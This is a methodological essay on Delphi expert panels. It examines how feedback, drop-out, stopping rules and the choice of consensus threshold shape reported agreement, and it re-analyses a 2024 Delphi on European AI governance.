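In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, many patients changed their scores after seeing the professionals' scores, but it was unclear whether they had learned something or deferred. The same doubt applies to any Delphi in which agreement rises between rounds. Panellists may have been persuaded by an argument they read, or they may have conformed after seeing where most people stood. Agreement may also have risen because the panel or the statement changed, without anyone changing their mind.

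### What organisers can send back

Suppose ten of 20 panellists strongly agree (5) that the EU should license the largest training runs, and the other ten strongly disagree (1). The average is 3. Panellists who see only the average may conclude that the group is neutral and move toward a position that nobody holds. A bar chart of all 20 ratings would show two equal camps, giving neither much reason to move. If the split were 17 to three, however, a bar chart would show the three dissenters how isolated they are.

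Organisers can also show panellists their own earlier answers. Someone who rated 40 statements six weeks ago won't remember most of the ratings, so without a reminder some changes between rounds will be accidental. A reminder also lets panellists see how far they are from the group, which may prompt them either to reconsider or to hold their view more firmly.

Of these kinds of feedback, only rationales give panellists a reason to change their answers beyond the fact that others disagree. But they take longer to read, and the organisers decide which to include. A list of 15 comments in favour and two against also shows which side has more support, even without percentages.

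### The pull of the median

Dalkey's experiments at RAND in 1968 show how strongly a statistic alone can draw people's answers toward it. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions that they had to estimate but the researchers knew the answers to, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds, the students usually saw the group's median and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

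Of 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Part of the improvement came from students who kept their answers. Dalkey explains that these holdouts tended to be more accurate than the others from the start. When the others moved toward the middle of the group, they pulled its average toward the holdouts, and so usually toward the truth.

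However, distance from the median influenced the students' changes much more than distance from the true answer did. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change tended to be. As a result, the spread of answers shrank more than the error did. For a given amount of spread, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. Readers who treat close agreement after feedback as a sign of accuracy will therefore tend to be overconfident.

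On a policy question, the median can still influence panellists, but there is no checkable answer to counter that influence. Organisers also cannot assume that the holdouts know more, because they may just be more stubborn or have more at stake.

Dalkey also tested whether answering a second time without feedback would help. In the two groups that did this, the medians improved on 13 of 40 questions and got worse on 16. In a comparison group that received feedback, they improved on 8 of 20 and got worse on 5. These numbers are weak evidence that feedback helps, although Dalkey thought the benefit was clear. When one of the first two groups received feedback in the third round, its median improved on six questions and got worse on six.

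Exchanging reasons did not help the students either. In one experiment, those whose second answers fell outside the middle range wrote down their reasons, and everyone read a summary before the third round. The group improved no more than one that exchanged only numbers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) then tried two other kinds of feedback in *The Delphi Method, IV*. Telling students their own percentile in the group, instead of the median and the range, brought no improvement. When students received a relevant fact along with the usual statistics, they changed more of their answers, and their answers became significantly more accurate.

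When students guess a number of telephones, one student's reasons may add little to what the others know, whereas a fact from outside the group is new to most of them. Organisers of a policy Delphi could likewise add evidence between rounds, such as how many companies a licensing rule would have covered last year. Their choice of facts could easily steer the panel, so panellists should be able to submit facts too.

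Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments on accuracy in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They warned that the laboratory versions differed from the original method in important ways, including the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback. They also urged researchers to study how individual judgments change.

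### A false average in a transport Delphi

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tested group pressure by giving their panel false feedback. In their chapter in Linstone and Turoff, 21 people in a transport planning class rated nine goals for an imaginary road or rail link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers altered the chart for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, so that its average rating appeared much lower than it was. They chose this goal partly because the panel seemed to agree on it. They sent no written comments with the chart.

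In the second round, some participants moved toward the false average. The organisers then sent back the real second-round ratings, which were higher than the false ones, and in the third round most of the original pattern returned. Ratings for the goal stayed slightly lower for the rest of the exercise. Scheibe and colleagues concluded that most participants wanted to be closer to what they believed was the consensus.

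The test covered one goal in one small class, and no control group saw the true chart. Some movement would have happened anyway, since several of the other goals' ratings changed by more than 20% without any deception, compared with 38% for the falsified goal, by the organisers' measure of change in the chart between the first two rounds. But the direction of the movement, and its reversal when the true ratings came back, are hard to explain by chance alone.

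The result also weakens a test Dalkey had proposed for value judgments. He suggested that convergence after feedback is some evidence that panellists are approximating a "correct" judgment. The transport panel moved toward a number the organisers had made up, so convergence can't be good evidence that a group has found the right answer.

At the end of the exercise, participants filled in a questionnaire about whether they had learned ideas from the feedback and had been able to explain their own. Those whose ratings had moved closest to the most common one were less likely to say they had, and were also less satisfied with the results. Scheibe and colleagues couldn't tell cause from effect. They worried that anonymity might encourage people to "capitulate, but only on paper", since nobody would ask them to defend the new rating. A planning agency that relied on such a consensus might later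 find that the participants opposed its plans.

### Who changes and who holds firm

Mulgrave and Ducanis, in the next chapter of the same volume, surveyed 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, in three rounds. The students saw the group's median, the middle range of answers and their own earlier answers. Some questions asked what people's values should be, a subject on which Mulgrave and Ducanis considered every participant fully qualified. They reported results for the most and least dogmatic students. On the values questions, between 59% and 72% of those outside the middle range changed their answers in the second round, compared with fewer than one in six of those inside it.

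Conformity probably explains only part of the convergence. Some people give an extreme rating by accident or on a whim, and would tend to give a more moderate one the second time even without feedback. Dalkey mentions contrary evidence that people stating a personal value converge very little after feedback. The difference may depend on how strongly people hold the value.

A Delphi on actual policy by Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) supports that explanation. It tracked changes of opinion in a panel that judged reforms to farming and forestry policy. The majority's position drove the changes, but people with extreme views and representatives of interest groups tended to hold firm. In Dalkey's experiments, by contrast, the students furthest from the median were generally the most likely to move. A student's wild guess about telephones has little basis, but a forest owner who rejects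 a reform may have thought about it for years. In a policy Delphi, agreement can therefore rise because people without strong views join the larger side, while the main opponents remain as far apart as before.

Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that anonymity doesn't remove social pressure. Panellists may still want to fit in, and they may assume that the majority knows something they don't. Deferring for the second reason can be reasonable. A labour lawyer might accept the engineers' view of whether regulators can measure computing power. But the engineers have no special authority on whether safety should come before growth, and if the lawyer also defers to them on that, the panel loses an independent judgment. Bolger and Wright add that consensus can reduce accuracy when the minority has a valid point.

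In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asked whether the method might simply produce consensus rather than greater accuracy. They modelled what made people change their forecasts of Australian rules football. Because match results show which forecasts were right, researchers can tell whether someone who joined the majority also became more accurate.

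In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call a change for the better "virtuous". In their account, how likely someone is to change an answer depends on the person, the situation, the method and how these interact. For example, a confident person might resist a large majority but accept a good argument if there is time to read it. In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how likely people were to change their answers but not how much virtuous change occurred. A higher rate of revision therefore does not prove that a panel is learning.

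### Feeding back reasons without the numbers

If a median attracts people regardless of the arguments, organisers could leave it out of the feedback. Meijering and Tobi tried this with real experts in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (2016). Before the second round, one group of experts received summary statistics and rationales, and the other only rationales.

The experts in both groups changed their opinions to about the same degree, but in one of the questionnaire's two sections the change in agreement differed significantly between the groups, mainly because agreement fell among those who had read only rationales. Without a median to move toward, people who change their minds can move in any direction. Lower agreement is a drawback for a forecaster who wants a single estimate, but it may be a gain for a policy Delphi in Turoff's sense, because the panel has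 uncovered more disagreement.

More experts dropped out of the group that received statistics. Perhaps some learned that they were in a small minority and saw no point in continuing, but the longer feedback may also have put people off. The experts wanted both kinds of feedback in the third round, although they tended to find the rationales somewhat more useful. Organisers could provide both by sending the rationales first, collecting new ratings, and then revealing the statistics.

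### Agreement that rises although nobody changes

In the invented panel below, 12 of 20 people agree in the first round that the EU should license the largest training runs, and eight disagree. Four different events then raise agreement from 60% to 80%.

| What happens between rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | People who changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five opponents leave | 12 of 20 | 12 of 15 | 0 |
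| Twenty supporters join | 12 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| The organisers change "should license" to "should consider licensing", and four opponents accept the new version | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Possibly 0 |
| Four opponents accept the case for licences | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 |

Under a rule that requires 75% agreement, all four panels move from no consensus to consensus. A report that gives only the two percentages would make the panels look the same.

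In the panel that lost five opponents, the organisers can find the mistake by recalculating the first round for the 15 people who stayed. Twelve of them already agreed, so agreement among these 15 was 80% in both rounds. If the five had stayed and kept their views, agreement in the second round would have been 60%, the same as in the first. For the full panel of 20 to reach 75%, three of the eight opponents would have had to change sides.

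Drop-out distorts the result less when the people who leave resemble those who stay. If three supporters and two opponents had left instead, nine of the remaining 15 would have agreed, which is still 60%. Organisers can check for a difference by comparing the two groups' first-round answers. In the original example, none of the leavers had agreed, compared with 80% of the stayers. Even if the two groups' first-round ratings are similar, the leavers might have responded differently to the feedback.

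Real panels lose enough people for this to matter. About a fifth of Saeri and colleagues' panel did not complete all three rounds, and only 12 of the 22 people who answered Ojanen and colleagues' first questionnaire answered the second.

Dropping statements can also raise the reported consensus. Suppose 20 of 40 statements reach consensus in the first round, and the organisers remove the ten with the least support "to shorten the questionnaire". If every remaining rating stays the same, the share of statements with consensus rises from 50% to 67% (20 of 30). The final report should therefore list every statement the panel rated, including those the organisers dropped or reworded.

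### Telling persuasion from conformity in the record

To find out why agreement rose, organisers need to link each person's answers across rounds. A code number can do this without revealing names. Organisers also need to ask everyone who changes a rating why they changed it. The invented panellists below all moved from "disagree" to "agree" on licences.

| Reason for the change | What probably happened |
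|---|---|
| "I hadn't realised that only about five companies would need one." | Persuasion by a fact |
| "The point about small firms being exempt answers my objection." | Persuasion by an argument |
| "The engineers say it's workable, and I can't judge that." | Deference on a factual question |
| "I seem to be the odd one out, so I'll go along with it." | Conformity |
| "I misread the statement last time." | A correction |

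*Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) analysed the reasons participants gave for changing their scores in three health Delphis. The most common was having had time to reflect (482 reasons, 23%). Another 424 (21%) involved thinking from someone else's point of view, and in 291 of these the participant attributed the change to seeing other people's scores. In all three surveys, more outcomes reached consensus in the second round than in the first. Some of that increase might have occurred if the organisers had simply asked the same people again after a pause.

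People don't always know why they changed their minds, and saying they reflected sounds better than admitting they gave in, so organisers should also look at the pattern of changes. Persuasion is more likely if panellists move both toward and away from the majority and their moves follow particular arguments. Conformity is more likely if nearly everyone moves toward the median regardless of the comments. In a later randomised trial, *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, Meijering and Tobi measured how many ratings experts changed separately from how far they moved toward the group's answer. A policy survey could easily report both.

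Dalkey also found that many more students than he expected moved straight to the nearest edge of the middle range, rather than somewhere else on the way to the median. In Gordon and Helmer's forecasting study, panellists who stayed outside that range had to give reasons, so anyone who wanted to save time had an incentive to move just inside it. Asking everybody for a reason would remove this incentive.

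The best test of whether panellists were persuaded or merely conformed is to show one randomly chosen half of the panel the ratings and the other half only the arguments. This requires a large panel, and even then the result may be unclear. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* tested ways of showing stakeholder groups' results and found no evidence that the choice affected how many outcomes the panel retained, possibly because agreement was already high in the first round. Smaller teams can wait a month and ask the people who changed sides for their view again, without showing them the group's answers. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Rowe and Wright's review, reports that evidence on agreement after the exercise suggests panellists sometimes alter their estimates just to conform.

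### Stopping at stability

The rule for ending the survey can also produce consensus. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* notes that organisers' criteria for stopping are often subjective. Even a fixed rule can mislead if it requires organisers to continue until a statement passes a threshold. Suppose a statement's true support is slightly below the threshold, and random changes in people's ratings give it a 20% chance of passing in any one round. If the rounds were independent, organisers who ran up to four rounds and stopped at the first pass would report consensus 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

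Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping when the ratings become stable, whether or not the panel agrees. For each point on the scale, the organisers take the difference between the numbers of people who chose it in two successive rounds. They add up these differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total, because one person who changes their rating lowers one count and raises another. They divide the result by the number of participants. For one of the nine transport goals, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, so the change was 6 of 21, or 29%. Between the second and third rounds it was 2 of 21, or 10%.

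They treated a change of less than 15% as stable, because about 15% of the participants who had chosen the most common rating moved away from it by the next round anyway. By the third round, eight of the nine goals met this standard. The exception was the goal that the design should be in harmony with its surroundings, where the change had grown from 24% to 33%. The 15% figure comes from a single class, so it is only a starting point for other organisers. In a panel of 20, 15% is three people.

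The advantage of this rule is that a lasting disagreement can count as a finished result. If 11 people support licences and nine oppose them, and two more rounds of argument leave that split almost unchanged, further rounds would mostly wear people down. Tired panellists may leave or give in, and either could create the consensus the organisers were waiting for.

But the measure compares totals, so it misses individual changes that cancel out. In the earlier example of the public computing centre, it would show a change of 0%, although four of the five panellists changed sides. Scheibe and colleagues preferred totals because they cared about the group's opinion, not the individuals'. Totals may be enough for weighting transport goals, but organisers who want to know whether the arguments have stopped changing people's minds should count individual changes too. They should also calculate stability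 only for people who answered both rounds.

The usual objection to letting organisers stop without agreement is that decision-makers need an answer. A minister who has to decide by autumn whether to put licences in a bill can't do much with "the panel remains divided", and a standards body has to include a requirement or leave it out. Organisers may also give up before the panel has found a compromise that most people would accept.

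A stable split still suggests to the minister that another round of consultation is unlikely to settle the matter. If the organisers have collected reasons, she can also see which objections the bill will face. She can still side with the majority, but that would be a political choice, because the panel reached no consensus. The standards body can keep its yes-or-no decision if it sets two separate rules in advance. The survey ends when answers are stable or the agreed maximum number of rounds is over, and the organisers apply the consensus threshold only after that. If a compromise emerges along the way, they can add it to the next round as a new statement.

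## Counting the answers: how one set of ratings yields different consensus claims

After the last round, the organisers use the ratings to decide which statements reached consensus. Ojanen and colleagues received 19 answers on the statement that the EU should regulate computing power: one "strongly disagree", three "disagree", four middle answers, seven "agree" and four "strongly agree". They reported no consensus, but the same answers would count as consensus under several other rules.

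| Consensus rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the panel agree | 11 of 19, or 58% | No consensus |
| More than half of the panel agree | 11 of 19, or 58% | Consensus |
| At least 70% of those who took a side agree | 11 of 15, or 73% | Consensus |
| The median is at least 4, and the middle half of the ratings span no more than one point | Median 4, span 1 | Consensus |
| Everyone gives the same rating | Five different ratings | No consensus |

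### Percentages, medians and RAND's test

Most organisers use a percentage threshold. They divide the number of panellists who agree, *a*, by the denominator, *n*, and the statement passes if this agreement share reaches the threshold. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% used some form of percentage. The median threshold was 75%, but thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. If organisers applied a 40% threshold to both agreement and disagreement, a panel split 40 to 60 would reach consensus for and against the same statement.

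The thresholds for labels such as "strong" or "high" vary just as much. Ojanen and colleagues call anything above 80% high consensus. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* sets strong consensus at 95% or more, moderate at 61% to 94%, and weak at 51% to 60%. Agreement of 85% would be high in the first study and moderate in the second, and the 58% on computing power would change from no consensus to weak consensus under the second scale.

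Other organisers use the median together with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But the IQR can miss a dissenting minority. If 16 of 20 panellists rate a statement 4 and the other four rate it 1, the IQR is 0, the same as for a unanimous panel.

RAND's test comes from a method for judging which medical treatments are appropriate. It uses a nine-point scale and the interpercentile range (IPR), the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles. A wide range suggests disagreement. However, the developers found that the width that indicated disagreement was smaller when ratings were symmetrical around the middle of the scale than when they leaned to one side, according to *Development of a core outcome set for behavioural weight management programmes*. They therefore made the permitted width depend on how far the ratings lean:

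- Asymmetry = the distance between 5 and the point halfway between the two percentiles
- Permitted width (IPRAS, the "interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry") = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry

If the IPR is larger than the permitted width, the panel disagrees. *Development of a Metric to Detect and Decrease Low-Value Prescribing* gives these constants and applies them to prescriptions for older adults. Here is the test for four invented panels.

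| 30th percentile | 70th percentile | IPR | Asymmetry | Permitted width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2.35 | Disagreement |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5.35 | Agreement |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6.85 | Agreement |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | Agreement |

The ratings in the top two rows are equally spread out, but those in the first row fall on both sides of the middle, while most in the second are 5 or above. The statement in the last row passes even though the panel doesn't support it, so organisers also need a minimum median, which the prescribing study set at 6.5.

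RAND's test can miss even more dissent than the IQR, because it excludes the lowest and highest 30% of ratings. If five of 20 panellists choose 1 and the other 15 choose 8, the 30th and 70th percentiles are both 8 and the IPR is 0. The panel therefore meets the test for agreement, even though a quarter of its members rejected the statement with the lowest possible rating.

Grant and Smart (2024), in *ROMPER*, adapted this test for public policies. Their experts rate and comment on each policy in three online rounds. Grant and Smart look for consensus on whether a policy would be effective and whether governments could implement it, so a panel can agree on the first and disagree on the second. They use the comments to explain the ratings and summarise each policy in a profile for decision-makers. They have published their protocols, data and code, so readers can apply a different test.

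### Choosing the rule after seeing the ratings

In *Defining consensus* (2014), Diamond and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage, with a median threshold of 75%. In 86 studies the organisers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Readers of the other 44 can't rule out that the organisers picked a rule that suited them after seeing the ratings. Seventy studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

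Reporting problems persisted in later health studies. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 of the 490 studies they assessed because they couldn't tell whether these were Delphi studies or how the organisers had determined consensus.

Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, tested how much the result could change if the consensus rule was chosen after the ratings were collected. They compared five types of rule: the median alone, the mean alone, each combined with a measure of spread, and the level of agreement. Depending on the rule, they found consensus on almost every question or on none. Organisers who try all five and publish one can therefore get nearly any result they want, even if every number in the report is correct.

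### Nine measures on simulated panels

Some measures of consensus also depend on the size of the panel. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, tested nine of them on panels of simulated experts, who rated questions from 1 to 10 at random in the first round. In the next two rounds each expert moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of ratings. A conformity setting *c*, between 0 and 1, determined how far:

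New rating = *c* × cluster average + (1 − *c*) × old rating, rounded to a whole number

With *c* at 0.5, an expert who answered 4 and was moving toward a cluster average of 8 would then answer 6. Birko and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and recorded how much the typical value of each measure varied as they changed one feature of the survey. The table shows this variation for five of the nine measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

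| Measure | What it describes | Change as the panel grows from 6 to 50 | Change as conformity rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of panellists with identical ratings | 0.015 | 0.480 |
| Mode | Share who chose the most popular rating | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Clustered mode | Share in the most popular group of neighbouring ratings | 0.130 | 0.200 |
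| Interquartile range | Spread of the middle half | 0.396 | 0.083 |

The number of questions hardly mattered. Panel size had its largest effect on the IQR, which varied by up to 0.396 of its nine-point maximum, or about 3.6 points. An IQR limit that works for 50 people may therefore be too strict or too lenient for six. The mode is also unreliable in a tiny panel, since two people out of six who happen to give the same rating make up 33%.

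The simulated experts had no arguments to read, so any increase in agreement came from conformity alone. Conformity could change kappa by half the length of its scale, so a high kappa in a real Delphi doesn't prove that the panellists persuaded one another. The IQR changed little with conformity, but that doesn't make it the best choice, because a good measure of closeness should change when opinions move closer together. Birko and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't simulate the effect of written feedback. Real experts also don't start with random opinions, so the figures are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting how a particular panel will behave.

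### Eighty per cent of whom?

Suppose 24 panellists consider the statement that the EU should license the largest AI training runs. Twelve agree, three disagree and nine choose "no judgment". Agreement is 80% among those who rated the statement (12 of 15) but 50% across the whole panel (12 of 24). With a 75% threshold, the organisers would report consensus if they counted only those who rated the statement, but not if they counted the whole panel.

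If all nine had given a rating, agreement could have been as low as 50%, if they were all opposed, or as high as 87.5% (21 of 24), if they were all in favour. In general, if *a* of *n* panellists agree and *m* give no judgment, the full panel's agreement share would lie between *a*/*n* and (*a* + *m*)/*n*, provided nobody else changes their rating. Agreement across the whole panel would have been 80% only if about 80% of the nine had agreed, and would have reached 75% only if at least six of them had.

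Which figure is more useful depends on why the nine abstained. If they are labour lawyers who know nothing about computing power, 80% is a reasonable description of informed opinion on the panel. If they abstained because the statement doesn't say who would issue the licences, the 50% figure is more useful to a minister, because the nine might oppose any particular licensing body.

Khodyakov and colleagues would avoid the problem by leaving out the "I do not know" option. They argue that people on a Delphi panel know the subject from work or experience, and can give their best guess first and revise it later. This gives every statement the same denominator, but it mixes guesses with considered ratings, and readers can't tell them apart. As an alternative, they mention letting panellists skip a statement and reporting how many answered it.

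Medians, like percentages, depend on which answers are counted. In *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, a Delphi on research practices, panellists rated the effectiveness and feasibility of proposed reforms or answered "don't know". The organisers left out the "don't know" answers, so the number of experts included in the medians and RAND tests differs from reform to reform.

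Organisers could also use everyone they invited as the denominator. Ojanen and colleagues used the same list of 203 contacts for both rounds, and 11 of them, or 5%, are known to support regulating computing power. If everyone else had answered, support could have been anywhere from 5% to 96%. That range is too wide to be useful as an estimate, but it shows that the 58% is very weak evidence about the views of the experts who didn't reply.

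### The Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues wanted to find out where experts disagreed about the EU's rules for AI, and whether a policy Delphi could help governments prepare for a technology that changes faster than laws do. They tested their questions at a meeting of experts in Brussels in October 2023 and ran the two rounds between April and June 2024. In all, 29 people took part. The first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. The second had six academics, one person from industry and the same number of people from each of the other two groups as before.

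The first questionnaire had 18 questions. Eight described a possible development and asked panellists to rate its probability and desirability on five-point scales. Others asked panellists to rank issues, which many found difficult because they considered several equally important. Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking from the second questionnaire, which had 12 questions and focused on specific policies.

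Twelve of the 22 panel members chose the concentration of power in AI companies as one of the main risks to democratic societies, more than chose any other risk. Disinformation came next with ten, followed by unfairness and discrimination with nine. Eighteen members thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation.

Ojanen and colleagues draw two main conclusions. The first is about keeping the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, from becoming outdated. The panel thought enforcement resources mattered more for this than two measures the EU has put a lot of faith in. Panellists gave enforcement resources an average importance of 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for a technology-neutral definition of AI (one that isn't tied to today's techniques) and 3.39 for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products before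 they have to comply fully with the law.

The second conclusion is that what the panel wanted differed from what it expected. On average, panellists rated strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade 4.38 for desirability but 2.91 for probability. New ways for citizens to take part in AI policy, such as citizens' panels, scored 4.14 and 2.82. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that talk of an "AI race" contributes to this gap by making desirable policies look like a way to lose the race.

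The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only the EU and that experts don't speak for the public. They also note that, with so few people from industry, the panel may have had more faith in formal regulation than a balanced one would. They think this imbalance matters less for the finding on enforcement, since companies also want legal certainty.

The five priorities came close to a tie in the ranking. Their average ranks ran only from 2.81 for the top priority to 3.14 for citizen participation, which came last, and every priority would average 3 if the panel had no preference at all. Ojanen and colleagues infer from this ranking that experts who have to choose prefer technical measures, but such small differences call for more caution.

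### Recounting the answers by direction

Ojanen and colleagues labelled each rating by the largest combined share of any two neighbouring answers. They called the consensus low if that share was above 60%, medium above 70% and high above 80%, using thresholds from an earlier policy Delphi by Meskell and colleagues. When the two answers are "agree" and "strongly agree", the result is an ordinary agreement share, but one of the two can also be the midpoint.

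This happened with the forecast that governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models because of safety concerns. One panellist thought it very unlikely, nine unlikely, two likely and one very likely, while nine chose "neutral". "Unlikely" and "neutral" together make up 18 of the 22 answers, or 82%, so the forecast counts as high consensus. But only ten panellists, or 45%, thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The 82% includes the nine who chose "neutral" and leaves out the one who chose "very unlikely".

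A stricter count keeps the same thresholds but includes only answers on one side of the midpoint. Ten of the 28 labelled ratings then lose their label.

| What the panel rated | Published consensus | Below the midpoint | Midpoint | Above the midpoint | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe restrictions on large models: probability | High, 82% | 10 | 9 | 3 | 45% |
| Severe restrictions on large models: desirability | Low, 67% | 5 | 6 | 10 | 48% |
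| Strong global governance by the end of the decade: probability | Low, 68% | 8 | 8 | 6 | 36% |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable: probability | Low, 67% | 5 | 9 | 7 | 33% |
| EU rules drive innovation abroad: probability | Low, 68% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 45% |
| Setting standards with industry: importance | Low, 61% | 3 | 5 | 10 | 56% |
| Regulatory sandboxes: importance | Low, 67% | 4 | 5 | 9 | 50% |
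| The EU's Data Act: importance | Low, 63% | 5 | 7 | 7 | 37% |
| The EU's Data Governance Act: importance | Low, 69% | 5 | 7 | 7 | 37% |
| Regulating the social adoption of AI: importance | Low, 69% | 1 | 7 | 11 | 58% |

The ratings of the Data Act are the clearest example of what can go wrong. Five people rated it somewhat unimportant as a complement to the AI Act, seven were neutral, five rated it somewhat important and two very important. Combining "neutral" with either neighbouring option gives twelve people, so the published label reports two consensus ranges, one from neutral to somewhat unimportant and the other from neutral to somewhat important.

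The other 18 ratings keep a label.

| Published level | Ratings with this label | Ratings that keep a label | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 5 | AI outpacing governments is likely (82%) and undesirable (86%); global governance is desirable (86%); enforcement resources are important (83%); the EU should not rely on self-regulation (about 80%) |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | Driving innovation abroad is undesirable (76%); important: updating the AI Act's rules (78%), the Digital Services Act (74%), and regulating AI infrastructure (74%), data collection (74%), model development (79%) and deployment (74%) |
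| Low | 15 | 6 | The AI Act's approach staying suitable is desirable (65%); important: a technology-neutral definition (61%), the risk-based approach (61%), data protection law (63%) and international cooperation on standards (63%); the EU should focus on adapting existing laws (63%) |

Each of the six remaining low labels would also be lost if one supporter had chosen the midpoint instead, because the share would no longer be above 60%.

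The conclusion about enforcement is well supported, since 15 of 18 people called the resources important and only nine said the same of sandboxes. The claim of a gap between desirable and probable policies needs rewording. The panel largely agreed that strong global governance was desirable, with 18 of 21 panellists wanting it, but disagreed about whether it would happen. Eight thought it unlikely, six thought it likely and eight were in the middle. Ojanen and colleagues describe global governance and citizen participation as the "most improbable" policies, but the panel gave a lower average probability to severe restrictions on large models (2.68). The averages for the two policies they name, 2.91 and 2.82, are also only just below the midpoint.

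The average probability score was lower than the average desirability score for all six developments that the panel wanted on balance, and higher for the two it didn't want. So the panel was fairly pessimistic, but the size of the gap means little because a point of desirability isn't comparable to a point of probability.

Ojanen and colleagues' rule can be defended as a measure of closeness. "Unlikely" and "neutral" are adjacent answers, and a panel that mostly gives those two is less divided than one split between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Rules based on neighbouring answers are also common. Schifano and Niederberger found them in 45% of the studies they reviewed, though many of these presumably counted only the top answers. Ojanen and colleagues also report the range openly in their tables, as "neutral to unlikely". But the word "consensus" can mislead when it is repeated without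 that range. They write that the survey showed "greater consensus or at least neutrality" than they had expected, and their rule counts some of that neutrality as consensus.

### A label that depends on one answer

The clearest policy result is the panel's rejection of industry self-regulation as a basis for the EU's AI policy. The published shares are 35% "strongly disagree", 45% "disagree", 10% neutral and 10% "agree". They imply 7, 9, 2 and 2 answers out of 20, so exactly 80% of the panel disagreed. Ojanen and colleagues call this high consensus, although their rule requires a share above 80%.

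The number of answers is also uncertain. Ojanen and colleagues say that 19 people answered this question, and the published average (1.95) and standard deviation (0.97) fit 19 answers split 7, 8, 2 and 2. With 20 answers, the standard deviation would be 0.94. If 19 people answered, 15 of them (78.9%) would have disagreed, which is only medium consensus. The percentages probably include a partly completed questionnaire that they otherwise excluded.

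Only two people supported self-regulation, whether 15 or 16 opposed it, so the substance of the finding doesn't change. But one incomplete questionnaire determines whether the finding appears in a list of only the "high consensus" results. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest checking for this kind of fragility by randomly assigning people to two panels that answer the same questions, and relying on the statements on which both panels agree. With 19 people, though, each panel would have only nine or ten.

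### Why they counted this way, and what the comments add

Ojanen and colleagues did not send back the full first-round results because they wanted a wide range of options, there was too much material, and people who joined in the second round had no earlier answers to revise. They added a comment box to every question so that readers wouldn't have to rely on the numbers alone.

The comments help explain why so many ratings fell at the midpoint. Nine of 21 panellists were neutral on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would remain suitable as AI improved. One participant found the law too complex and its definitions too broad. Another was hopeful because the Act can be amended, but noted that past updates had been slow. A third thought the answer would depend more on how well European institutions performed than on the text. If so, the midpoint may have been the most sensible answer in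 2024.

Comments can also reveal disagreement that the ratings miss. Panellists gave similar scores for how serious the risks of AI were, but some were thinking of harms in the next few years and others of humanity's long-term survival. One participant supported technology neutrality for regulation in general but suspected that a neutral definition of "AI" was a distraction. That person could have given the definition a low score, which a reader of the table would have taken for opposition to the whole principle.

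### What organisers should publish

Khodyakov and colleagues want organisers to choose their consensus rule before collecting data, and to register it publicly with the rest of the plan. The report should give the dates of each round, the number of people who answered each question, and the denominator of every participation rate. It should also list the final statements with their ratings and say how the organisers handled missing answers, for instance whether they counted the last rating of anyone who left early. Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend quoting dissenting comments.

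They also provide a checklist of 16 questions for judging a finished study. The four central questions cover the method's basic features: anonymity, repeated ratings of the same items, a statistical summary and feedback. A "no" to any of these should lower the study's overall grade by at least one level on a four-level scale. The survey by Ojanen and colleagues would get a "no" for both repetition and feedback, although appraisers may take the type of Delphi into account.

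Two reporting guidelines from 2024 apply to Delphi studies. ACCORD, by Gattrell and colleagues (2024), covers consensus methods in general and has 35 items, 21 of them about methods. DELPHISTAR, published in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (2024), is specific to Delphi studies. Both teams used a Delphi to decide what to include. For DELPHISTAR, the organisers invited 1,072 experts, of whom 91 completed the first round. They kept the items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

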